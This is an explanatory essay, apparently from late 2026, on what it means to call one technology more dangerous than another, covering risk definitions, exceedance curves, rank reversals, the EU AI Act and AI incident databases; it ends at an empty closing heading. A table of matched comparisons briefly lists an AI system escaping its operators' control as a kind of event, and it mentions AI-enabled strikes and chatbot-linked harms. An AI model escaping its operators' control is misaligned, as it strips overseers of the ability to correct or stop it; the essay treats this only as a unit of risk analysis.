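# What it means to call one technology more dangerous than another

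## What it means to say one technology is more dangerous

To call one technology more dangerous than another is to compare the harm that each does or could do. People make such comparisons about coal and nuclear power, driving and flying, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies use them to decide what to restrict and which safety measures to pay for. Most of the vocabulary for making these comparisons precise comes from risk analysis, a field whose practitioners have never fully agreed on what "risk" means.

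In an interview on September 15, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders said the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons, CBS News reported. His claim could mean several different things.

Sanders could mean that AI will kill more people in an average year than nuclear weapons will. The claim could also be that the worst thing AI could do is worse than the worst nuclear war, however likely either is. Or it could be that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a disaster that kills, say, a hundred million people. It could also be that damage from AI would be harder to reverse. The word "potential" rules out a count of the people each technology has killed so far, but it fits all four readings, and a person can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

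### Hazard and risk

Press coverage of processed meat shows how such comparisons can go wrong. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced that it had put processed meat in Group 1, its category for agents that cause cancer in humans. Group 1 already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. A few days earlier, the *Daily Mail* had reported that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". On the day of the announcement, *The Guardian* listed bacon, sausages and ham among the most carcinogenic substances, along with cigarettes and asbestos. Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) quoted both lines and rated the comparison inaccurate.

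IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, as the WHO explained in *Cancer* (2015), a page of questions and answers. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are in the same group, but the WHO attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about 1 million to tobacco smoking.

Ranking by strength of evidence can even give the opposite order to ranking by harm. IARC found only limited evidence that red meat causes cancer and placed it a step below processed meat, as a probable cause. But if the link is real, diets high in red meat could cause up to 50,000 deaths a year, according to the WHO page, which is more than its figure for processed meat.

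Yearly deaths across the world are not much help to one person deciding what to eat, and Full Fact quoted two statisticians on the individual's odds. About 6 in every 100 people normally get bowel cancer. If all 100 ate 50 grams of processed meat every day of their lives, the number would rise by 18%, to about 7. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day raises the lifetime chance of lung cancer in Britain from around 1 in 100 to more than 20 in 100. Smoking is far worse on all three measures, though the size of the gap depends on the measure: about thirtyfold in yearly deaths, about twentyfold in extra cases per 100 people, and over a hundredfold in the percentage increase. In other comparisons, changing the measure often changes which of the two ranks as more dangerous.

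The newspapers had mixed up hazard and risk. A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. *Risk* is the set of possible harms and their probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. A person crossing in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one because the ship is a safeguard. In their account, more safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it.

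Group 1 lists things that scientists are confident are hazards, however large or small the risk they pose. The same distinction applies to AI and nuclear weapons. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons can destroy cities, while people still dispute whether AI could kill on that scale. This difference in the strength of evidence does not by itself settle which carries the greater risk.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

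Even specialists have struggled to define "risk". When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to do so. According to Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the committee worked for four years, gave up, and recommended that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Stan Kaplan, an engineer who recounted this at the society's 1996 meeting, remarked that half the problems in the world come from people using the same words with different meanings.

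The definition that Kaplan had published with John Garrick in 1981 is a good one to choose, because it keeps apart things that looser definitions run together. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? Each possible answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

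R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick defined hazard as the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), which is their definition of risk without the probabilities.

An invented chemical plant shows how to use the definition. Suppose that only three things can happen there in a year.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
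| Small leak | 0.09 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Explosion | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The second and third columns give the *loss distribution*, which lists the possible amounts of harm in a period and the probability of each. The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row up. The chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 0.01, and the chance of at least 10 is that 0.01 plus the 0.09 for a leak, or 0.10. A plot of these sums against the number of deaths is a staircase that falls from left to right, and with many finely divided scenarios it becomes a smooth curve. Kaplan and Garrick called it the risk curve, but *exceedance curve* is more descriptive, because the curve shows the probability of harm at least as large as each given level. If X is the harm in a year, the height of the curve at x is P(X ≥ x).

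The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, contains the best-known early examples of these graphs, with air crashes and dam failures plotted on the same axes. One end of such a graph shows how likely any harm is, and the other shows how severe the harm can be.

Many people shorten all this to "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick thought the phrase misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". One certain death every year and a 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths both multiply to one death a year. But a town could plan for one death a year more easily than for decades without any, followed by a year with 100. Multiplying hides this difference, which many people care about, so Kaplan and Garrick held that a single number is not enough to express the idea of risk.

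Critics of the Reactor Safety Study also objected that the number of possible scenarios is infinite, so any risk analysis leaves some out, and an omitted scenario may be the one that matters. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst estimates the probability of this category like any other, and always has at least one piece of evidence, that no such scenario has happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that the alternatives to a reactor have unlisted scenarios too, so an incomplete list alone doesn't count against reactors.

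This is a fair reply for a technology with a long record. It is weaker for a new one, since a few years without an event are poor evidence that such events are rare. The absence of past events is also evidence only about how often the unknown thing happens. It gives the analyst very little basis for estimating how bad it would be, which is the third entry in the triplet.

### Six measures, three technologies

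To call one technology more dangerous than another, a person has to reduce two exceedance curves to a single verdict. There are six common ways to do this, and three invented technologies show how much the results can differ.

Suppose technology A is certain to kill 1,000 people every year. Technology B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Technology C has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and otherwise kills nobody. A and C have 1 billion users each, and B has 1 million.

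*Realized harm* is harm that has already happened and that investigators can attribute to the technology. It is the sum of the harm in each year so far, x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T. After 50 years, A has killed 50,000 people. B has most likely killed none, because the chance of getting through 50 years without the disaster is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. For C, the chance is about 99.995%. A historian who counted deaths would rank A first and could not tell B or C from a harmless technology.

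*Rate of harm* is harm divided by a measure of use or exposure, such as miles, users or units of energy:

rate = harm ÷ exposure

The harm in the numerator can be a past count or an expected future figure. For these three technologies, the useful measure is expected deaths per user, which is 1 a year per million users for A, 8 for C and 100 for B. B ranks highest because its expected deaths are divided among so few users. Changing the denominator alone can change the conclusion. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) cite an example from the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch, in which coal mines between 1950 and 1970 became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to prefer the figure per ton, and a union leader has reason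 to prefer the figure per employee.

The *worst case* is the largest harm among the scenarios included in the comparison, or max xᵢ. It is 1,000 deaths in a year for A, 1 million for B and everyone for C. The formula leaves out probability, so comparing worst cases means comparing hazards. If C's yearly chance fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, its worst case would not change. Somebody has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to include, and that decision can change the worst case.

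*Irreversibility* is the degree to which a harm, or the decision that led to it, cannot be undone. It has no standard formula. Every death is final for the person who dies, so the three technologies differ on this measure in what the survivors can still do. A government can ban A after a bad year and stop the deaths. A country eventually recovers from B's disaster, though the loss is terrible, but C's disaster leaves nobody alive to recover.

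*Expected loss* is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

E(X) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

The expected harm from C is 8,000 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 from A and 100 from B. Expected harm is measured per year, whether in deaths or in euros. Engineers use this measure so much that some simply call it risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, describes that usage before turning to Kaplan and Garrick's more general definition. C will never kill 8,000 people in a year, because in any given year it kills either nobody or everybody.

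*Tail probability*, written P(X > *t*), is the probability that harm X exceeds a stated high threshold *t*. With the threshold at 100,000 deaths in a year, the probability is zero for A, 1 in 10,000 for B and 1 in 1,000,000 for C, so B ranks as the most dangerous. The ranking depends on the threshold: at 10 million deaths, B's probability falls to zero and C ranks as the most dangerous.

| Measure | A | B | C | Most dangerous |
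|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely realized deaths over 50 years | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Expected deaths a year per million users | 1 | 100 | 8 | B |
| Worst case in a year | 1,000 | 1 million | 8 billion | C |
| Irreversibility | users can stop | survivors can recover | no survivors | C |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 100 | 8,000 | C |
| Chance of over 100,000 deaths in a year | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | B |

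Each of the three technologies is the most dangerous by at least one measure. B causes the fewest expected deaths a year but the most per user. A *rank reversal* occurs when changing the measure or the unit changes the order, even if the technologies stay the same.

The exceedance curves show why the reversals occur. In these simple cases, each curve is flat until it drops to zero at a single point. A's curve is the highest, at certainty, but drops at 1,000 deaths. B's stays at 1 in 10,000 up to 1 million deaths. C's is the lowest but extends to 8 billion. So A's curve is highest for harms up to 1,000 deaths, B's from there to 1 million, and C's beyond that. If one curve were never below another and somewhere above it (*dominance*), many of the disagreements would disappear. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that when curves cross, the two risks are plainly different, but nobody can readily call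 either one bigger.

Part of the long disagreement between experts and the public about danger looks like an example of this. Kunreuther and Slovic reported that experts tend to equate risk with expected annual deaths, while other people also weigh dread, fairness, control and the potential for catastrophe. In the years before they wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency had spent most of its budget on hazardous waste, mainly because the public saw waste sites as the country's most serious environmental threat. Experts rated other hazards, such as indoor air pollution, as more serious risks to health. The two groups may have disagreed about some facts, but they were also answering different questions, so more statistics about expected deaths would not have resolved their disagreement.

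Kunreuther and Slovic drew a stronger conclusion, that "real risk" does not exist, because every estimate depends on someone's models and judgments about what to count. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that risk depends on what the observer knows, but held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. Even if Kaplan and Garrick are right, agreeing on the probabilities does not settle which technology is more dangerous. The probabilities for the invented technologies A, B and C are stipulated, so nobody can dispute them, but the ranking still changes from row to row of the table. Somebody has to choose which row to use, and that choice depends on what the comparison is for.

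### The form of a complete claim

A claim that one technology is more dangerous than another is either true or false once the speaker has specified five things: the two units being compared, the period, the measure of danger and the evidence. A *unit of comparison* may be a whole field, one application, one product or one kind of event.

The comparison between cigarettes and bacon fits this form easily. Tobacco smoking worldwide is more dangerous than diets high in processed meat, measured by cancer deaths per year, according to estimates the WHO cited in 2015. The *Daily Mail* left the measure out of its comparison, and its readers assumed the wrong one.

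Speakers most easily forget the last blank, the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick told of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for the mail, the man would have said of course not, and anyone who knew about the snake would have said yes. Their answers would have differed because they had different evidence, even though they were judging the same act and the same kind of harm.

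Evidence about rare disasters is often thin, and which technology counts as more dangerous can depend on it. C has more expected deaths than A if its yearly chance of disaster is about one in a million. At one in 8 million the two are equal, and at one in 10 million C's expected toll is 800 a year, which makes A the more dangerous. An observer could not tell from 50 years without a disaster which of those figures is right. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this kind of doubt by drawing a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence, so that a reader can see how far the true curve might lie from the best guess.

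The senator's comparison takes more work to complete. One version would be that AI systems of every kind, in all countries, are more likely than the world's existing nuclear weapons to cause over 100 million deaths in a single year before 2057, judging by named forecasts and the record of near misses. Someone else might mean only the most capable AI models, only the next ten years, or the worst case regardless of probability, and that claim could be true even if the first is false. Anyone making the comparison also has to decide which technology to attribute deaths to, for example when a government launches its missiles because of a false warning from an AI system.

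## Deciding what is being compared

Senator Sanders compared AI, a whole field of technology, with nuclear weapons, one application of a different field. This mismatch favors the conclusion that AI is more dangerous before anyone has looked at the evidence. People often choose the unit of comparison by using the noun that comes to mind, so they can settle an argument without noticing they have made a choice.

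In the mid-1990s, a committee of the US National Research Council used chlorine to illustrate the problem in *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*. An analyst who studies pollution by chlorine compounds can assess a narrow class of them, such as dioxins, or treat chlorine itself as the hazard and assess all the thousands of organochlorines. The committee wrote that toxicology should inform this choice, but that it also takes judgment. If dioxins are the problem, a government has reason to clean up the processes that release them, whereas if chlorine is the problem, it has reason to phase out a large part of what the chemical industry makes. The committee warned that an analysis based on only one of these definitions might not satisfy either the industry or the advocates of pollution prevention.

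Using the narrow unit avoids condemning a harmless compound because it resembles a harmful one. Using the broad unit makes sense if the compounds come from the same processes and testing thousands of them one at a time would take decades. When the evidence concerns one unit and the conclusion another, as when a study of dioxins ends with a recommendation about chlorine, the writer may have chosen a unit without saying so.

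Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, many of them poor and African American, already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites when a soil decontamination plant was proposed there. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate only the extra health risk from the new plant. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study all the pollution in Chester together, including how the hazards interact. The choice of what to measure mattered because one more plant might add little risk, while the total might still be more than anyone should have to live with.

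### Fields and applications

Nuclear technology has three large applications: weapons, electric power and medicine. Their records are very different. Someone who cites Hiroshima as evidence about power stations, or cured cancer patients as evidence about warheads, is judging one application by the record of another.

Suppose the applications of a field cause harms h₁, h₂, …, hₙ in a given year. Harm in this sense is never negative, so the field's total H is at least as large as the harm from any one application j:

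H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≥ hⱼ

This is true whatever happens that year, so P(H ≥ x) ≥ P(hⱼ ≥ x) for every level of harm x. The field's exceedance curve is never below any of its applications' curves. Its realized harm, worst case, expected loss and tail probability are therefore all at least as large as those of any application. We can conclude without any data that nuclear technology is at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons by these four measures.

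The same arithmetic makes it lopsided to compare all of AI with nuclear weapons. The AI side includes every crash, fraud, cyberattack and future catastrophe that any AI system causes. The nuclear side leaves out reactor accidents and radiotherapy errors, though adding them would hardly change its worst case. If AI as a whole is less dangerous than nuclear weapons, then so is each application of AI. But AI as a whole could be more dangerous even if no single application is, because many moderate harms could add up to a larger total.

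Matched pairs avoid the problem:

| Unit | AI | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field | all AI | weapons, power and medicine together |
| Military application | AI-guided weapons | nuclear weapons |
| Medical application | AI that reads scans | radiotherapy |
| Product | one AI model | one reactor design |
| Kind of event | an AI system escapes its operators' control | someone launches a missile without authority |

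A mismatched comparison is sometimes the right one. A legislator deciding whether to slow down AI as a whole needs an estimate for the entire field, because the same research and often the same models serve both harmless and harmful uses. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) points out that models that help design drugs could also help someone make a new pathogen. An application is the better unit when a government can restrict it and leave the rest of the technology alone, as arms control treaties limit warheads without restricting radiotherapy.

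When a writer doesn't say what is being compared, the sign is usually a noun that changes partway through. Makrehchi likens AI to nuclear technology in general, but the paper's table of historical turning points lists nuclear weapons, and the threat to civilization it mentions comes from the weapons. Elsewhere, the paper clearly separates different uses of AI. In Makrehchi's view, most uses, such as coding assistants and customer service, need only familiar tools like audits and liability, while extreme applications call for precautions against catastrophe. A speaker can also define what is being compared partly by who uses it, as Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates does when he warns about people with ill intent using AI.

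### Rates and Simpson's paradox

A field can have a lower death rate per use than some of its applications, even though it does at least as much total harm as any one of them. Its rate is an average over all its applications, so it lies between their lowest and highest rates. Adding a safe application lowers the field's rate, while the total harm stays the same or rises.

One technology can be more dangerous than another in every application and still have a lower average risk. For example, suppose two hypothetical technologies, X and Y, each have 100 million uses per year, some low-risk and some high-risk.

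| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk uses | 99 million | 99.9 million |
| Deaths per million low-risk uses | 1 | 2 |
| High-risk uses | 1 million | 0.1 million |
| Deaths per million high-risk uses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total deaths | about 1,100 | about 400 |
| Deaths per million uses overall | about 11 | about 4 |

Y is twice as deadly as X in low-risk uses and twice as deadly in high-risk uses, yet across the whole field its rate is little more than a third of X's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because the overall rate depends on the mix of uses as well as on the danger of each:

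overall rate = (share of low-risk uses × low rate) + (share of high-risk uses × high rate)

High-risk uses make up 1% of X's uses and 0.1% of Y's. If Y had X's mix of uses, its overall rate would be about 22 deaths per million, compared with 11 for X. If X had Y's mix, its overall rate would be about 2, compared with 4 for Y. Y is twice as dangerous as X under either mix.

Both rankings are correct, but they suit different decisions. A hospital choosing between X and Y for a particular job should compare their rates for that job, which favor X. An insurer that will cover every use of one technology next year, in the present mix, should use the overall rates, which favor Y. But the insurer's ranking may not last. If people avoid Y for high-risk work because they know it is worse at such work, their caution keeps Y's overall rate low, and the rate would rise if they became less careful.

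This error is especially easy to make with AI. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says in *Risk levels* that the vast majority of AI applications pose no particular risk, such as spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games. Each additional spam filter lowers the death rate per use for AI as a whole without making anyone safer from the dangerous applications. An overall rate with no breakdown by application is a reason for suspicion, especially when the two technologies being compared do different jobs.

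### How the EU divides AI

European Union legislators chose two units to regulate when they wrote the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One set of rules depends on what people use an AI system for, and the other covers general-purpose models however people use them.

The EU AI Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. These are two of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, and the definition gives no formula for combining them. It also doesn't fit some of the harms the Act covers very well. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the puzzle that such a definition seems to call for numbers, while the Act also protects fundamental rights, which people usually assess in words.

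*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers in the EU's rules on uses of AI. The EU prohibits uses with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk uses tightly, requires openness about limited-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses largely alone. The high-risk tier includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Because the tiers apply to uses and not to AI as a whole, the same language model could be minimal-risk in a computer game and high-risk in software that screens job applicants.

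One reason to divide by use is that harm depends heavily on context. But one model can underlie thousands of products, so a flaw in it may show up in all of them, and some dangerous abilities exist before anyone has picked a use. The rules on models address these problems. The European Commission's text defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The most advanced ones may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the products built on them.

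As of early December 2026, the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models are already being applied, but most of its rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Providers of those models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. While legislators were still negotiating the delay, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office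 Actually Have?* noted that it would not directly affect enforcement against model providers.

The July amendments also narrowed the definition of a product's "safety component", one of the grounds on which an AI system can count as high-risk. The old definition risked covering too many systems. Under the new one, a system whose only purpose is convenience, efficiency or helping the user does not count as a safety component, even inside a regulated product. A change like this can reduce the number of high-risk systems without any change to the systems themselves. Anyone comparing counts of "high-risk AI" across years should check the definition used and whether the speaker means a listed use or a powerful model.

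A European Union prohibition in effect since December 2, 2026 covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system meant for this purpose, or one that predictably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users may not make such material with any AI system, even a lawful one whose safeguards they have to get around.

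### Harm with more than one cause

If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen and a laboratory to make it, a statistician could count the resulting deaths under AI, under biology or under both. Counting them under both requires care, because adding the two totals would count the same deaths twice.

The categories overlap in one of the best-known rankings of global dangers, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of experts about 33 risks. By its definitions, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen is an adverse outcome of AI, a release of a biological weapon and, since man-made pathogens count, an infectious disease. Biotechnology is part of a fourth category. Other surveys have the same difficulty. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong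 to two of their categories.

One way to assign the deaths is to estimate how many fewer there would be without each technology. Suppose an attack that would kill 1 million people has a 3% chance of happening in the next decade, so the expected toll is 30,000 deaths. Without AI the chance would be 1%, and without modern biotechnology it would be zero. Removing AI would therefore prevent 20,000 expected deaths, and removing biotechnology would prevent all 30,000. These add up to 50,000, more than the expected toll, because the 20,000 deaths that require both technologies are counted twice.

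Both figures are valid. Each shows what controlling that technology could achieve, so this is the right method for deciding where to intervene. Double counting occurs only when someone adds the figures to get a total. Official statistics that must add up need a different method, such as recording each death under a single cause or splitting it between causes. Splitting keeps the total right, but whether AI is assigned a half or two thirds of an attack that needed both technologies is largely a matter of convention.

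When only two technologies are compared, the harm they share often matters less than it seems. Let a be the expected deaths from AI alone, n the expected deaths from nuclear weapons alone, and s the expected deaths from nuclear wars that start because of an AI error. An analyst who counts s on both sides compares a + s with n + s, so the result depends only on whether a is larger than n. An analyst who counts s only for AI compares a + s with n, and if s is large, that choice alone may determine the result. A sign of this one-sided counting is a scenario that appears on only one technology's list but could not happen without the other technology.

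### Gross harm, net harm and the alternative

Radiotherapy machines have injured patients and cured many more. *Gross harm* counts only the injuries. *Net harm* also takes account of what would have happened without the technology:

net harm = harm with the technology − harm with the alternative

Suppose self-driving cars kill 300 people in a year, on trips where human drivers would have killed 500. The gross harm is 300 deaths, and the net harm is −200, so the cars have saved 200 lives. But if the passengers would otherwise have taken buses, which would have killed 50, the net harm is 250 deaths. Calling the cars "safer" without naming the alternative therefore leaves out what determines whether the claim is true.

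Analysts have left out important alternatives before. In the 1970s, they compared coal and nuclear power as ways to meet future U.S. electricity needs. The National Academies committee recalled that they did not consider slowing the growth of demand instead. People who favored saving energy therefore thought even a careful ranking of the two fuels addressed the wrong question.

Sometimes the list of alternatives depends on a disputed fact. In the early 1990s California sprayed the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, and the debate centered on the danger to residents. State officials assumed that the flies had arrived recently on infested fruit and that spraying would wipe them out. Critics replied that the flies were already breeding in the state, so spraying could not eradicate them. If the critics were right, the useful comparison was between spraying and biological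 methods of controlling an established pest.

Net harm is the better measure for deciding whether to adopt or ban a technology, because a ban brings back whatever the technology replaced. There is a good case for using gross harm to judge danger in the ordinary sense. The people harmed are often not the ones who benefit, and a national average is little comfort to people in a city like Chester. Subtracting benefits also breaks the rule about fields and applications, because the lives saved by nuclear medicine can bring the net harm of nuclear technology below that of nuclear weapons. The same can happen with AI. A comparison is suspect if it counts the benefits of one technology but only the harms of the other.

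Even a gross figure depends on which losses count. In 1987 two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil pried open a capsule of radioactive cesium from an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. By that count it was a local accident, as the National Academies committee observed. But the cleanup cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of farm products from the whole state then fell by half. Sales of manufactured goods also suffered, though the goods could not plausibly have been contaminated. The accident would rank well below many bus crashes by deaths, but not by financial losses.

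### The time horizon

A new technology can be less dangerous than an established one over a short period but more dangerous over a longer one. Suppose the established technology kills 1,000 people every year, while the new one kills 100 in its first year and its annual toll then doubles every year. After two years, the established technology has killed 2,000 people and the new one 300. The new technology's total passes the established one's during the sixth year, and after ten years it is 102,300, compared with 10,000.

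The World Economic Forum's survey contains a reversal like this. In August and September 2025 the Forum asked experts to rate the likely impact of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and averaged the scores. Over two years, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th, behind biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards at 28th. Over ten years, AI ranked 5th and the weapons and hazards 20th. AI rose further in the ranking than any other risk. The weapons and hazards category includes accidents at chemical plants and nuclear power stations, so the comparison is not quite AI against weapons of mass destruction.

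The World Economic Forum gives two possible explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may have seen the dangers of AI as still distant, or they may have counted them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation, which ranked 2nd. The second explanation concerns how respondents categorized the dangers, not when they expected them. It also does little to explain AI's climb to 5th place in the ten-year ranking, because the categories overlap just as much over that period.

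Respondents to the same survey also picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th with 4% of the votes, a much higher rank over an even shorter period. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in a vote like this, but they have less influence on an average of everyone's scores.

It is also unclear what respondents took "over ten years" to mean. A risk can't do less harm over ten years than over the first two of those years. Yet the average severity score for geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar weapons) was lower at ten years than at two. Many respondents must have rated how bad things would be later in the period, or in a typical year, instead of adding up the harm. So the ten-year ranking should not be read as a ranking of total damage by 2036.

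A short horizon suits decisions that a government can revise next year, and forecasts for it are usually more reliable. A long horizon is better for technologies whose use or power is growing fast, and for decisions that will be hard to reverse. When a claim gives no date, the verb often shows which period the speaker means: "is dangerous" suggests the present, and "could be" suggests an unstated future. The most misleading comparisons set one technology's past against another's future. Someone who answers a forecast about AI by pointing out how few people it has killed so far has changed the period, as has someone who compares AI's possible victims in 2050 with the number of people killed by nuclear weapons since 1945.

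## Counting harm already done: totals and rates

The most direct way to compare two technologies is to count the people each has already killed. On the night of March 9–10, 1945, American bombers burned down a large part of Tokyo with ordinary incendiary bombs. Five months later, a single aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, compared the two attacks in 1946:

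| | Tokyo | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 |
| Dead and missing | 83,600 | 70,000 to 80,000 |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Dead per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 15,000 |

On these figures the fire raid killed slightly more people. Later estimates are higher for both cities, often around 100,000 for Tokyo and 140,000 for Hiroshima by the end of 1945, which reverses the order. The totals are close either way, yet hardly anyone would call the two weapons about equally dangerous. The Tokyo raid killed about 300 people per bomber. The Survey estimated that the Air Force would have needed 220 bombers to do the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs.

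Over the whole war, ordinary bombs killed far more people than atomic ones, because air forces used them for years and used the atomic bomb twice. A total is the product of two things:

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

A new or rarely used technology has a small second factor, so its total can be low however dangerous each use is.

Totals are still the right measure of where a society is losing the most lives. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, a collection of seminar papers, observed that a severe car accident may seem very unlikely to one driver and quite likely to a government agency concerned with national losses. Motor vehicles caused 47,700 deaths in the United States in 1977. An agency with a budget for preventing deaths needs that figure, even though the risk on any one drive was tiny.

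Before adding up deaths, someone has to decide which ones the technology caused. After a bombing or a plane crash, investigators can usually identify the victims. But a doctor cannot tell whether a particular lung cancer came from a power station's smoke, so epidemiologists estimate how many extra deaths occurred among the people who breathed it. Counting only identified victims for one technology but including estimated victims for another biases the comparison against the second. AI deaths are also difficult to attribute because the harm often depends partly on a person's decision. When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, relatives and the company may disagree about whether the death would have happened anyway.

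### What AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, some twelve times as many. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the two collections add entries.

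People submit news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system that played an important part. A system did not play an important part if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, but it need not be the main cause. Editors record allegations and do not judge whether they are true.

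Under the rule for near harm, editors count an incident in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The archive therefore leaves out many faults and is a poor guide to how often AI systems begin to go wrong.

Entries also vary enormously in scale. In one, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, which reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. In a third, the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake. Each counts as one incident, so the number of entries, unlike a death toll, doesn't measure how much harm was done. MIT has a tracker in which a language model scores the severity of each incident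 across ten categories of harm. The scores help account for differences in scale, but they are based on the same reports and have the same gaps.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify the articles about each event, and the event gets the most common label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to form a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

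The monitor counts hazards, so a warning can become an entry. It logged a hazard when Elon Musk said in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, and another when a British minister advised people to keep two bank accounts in case of cyberattacks. Anyone who quotes the 19,565 entries as harms done by AI is therefore also counting warnings about harms it might do.

Where editors look also affects the count. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. A similar search in another small country might produce a similar cluster. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports are probably overrepresented,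 and that a lack of records is not evidence that no incidents occurred.

The trend over time is hard to read for the same reason. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, noted that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI may have become more harmful per use over those years, but people may also have used it more, or journalists may have paid it more attention. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share depends on how much journalists write about AI, so it doesn't measure harm per use. To learn whether AI is becoming safer to use, an analyst would need to divide harms by a measure of use, such as hours, and neither collection has that figure.

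### What a clean record proves

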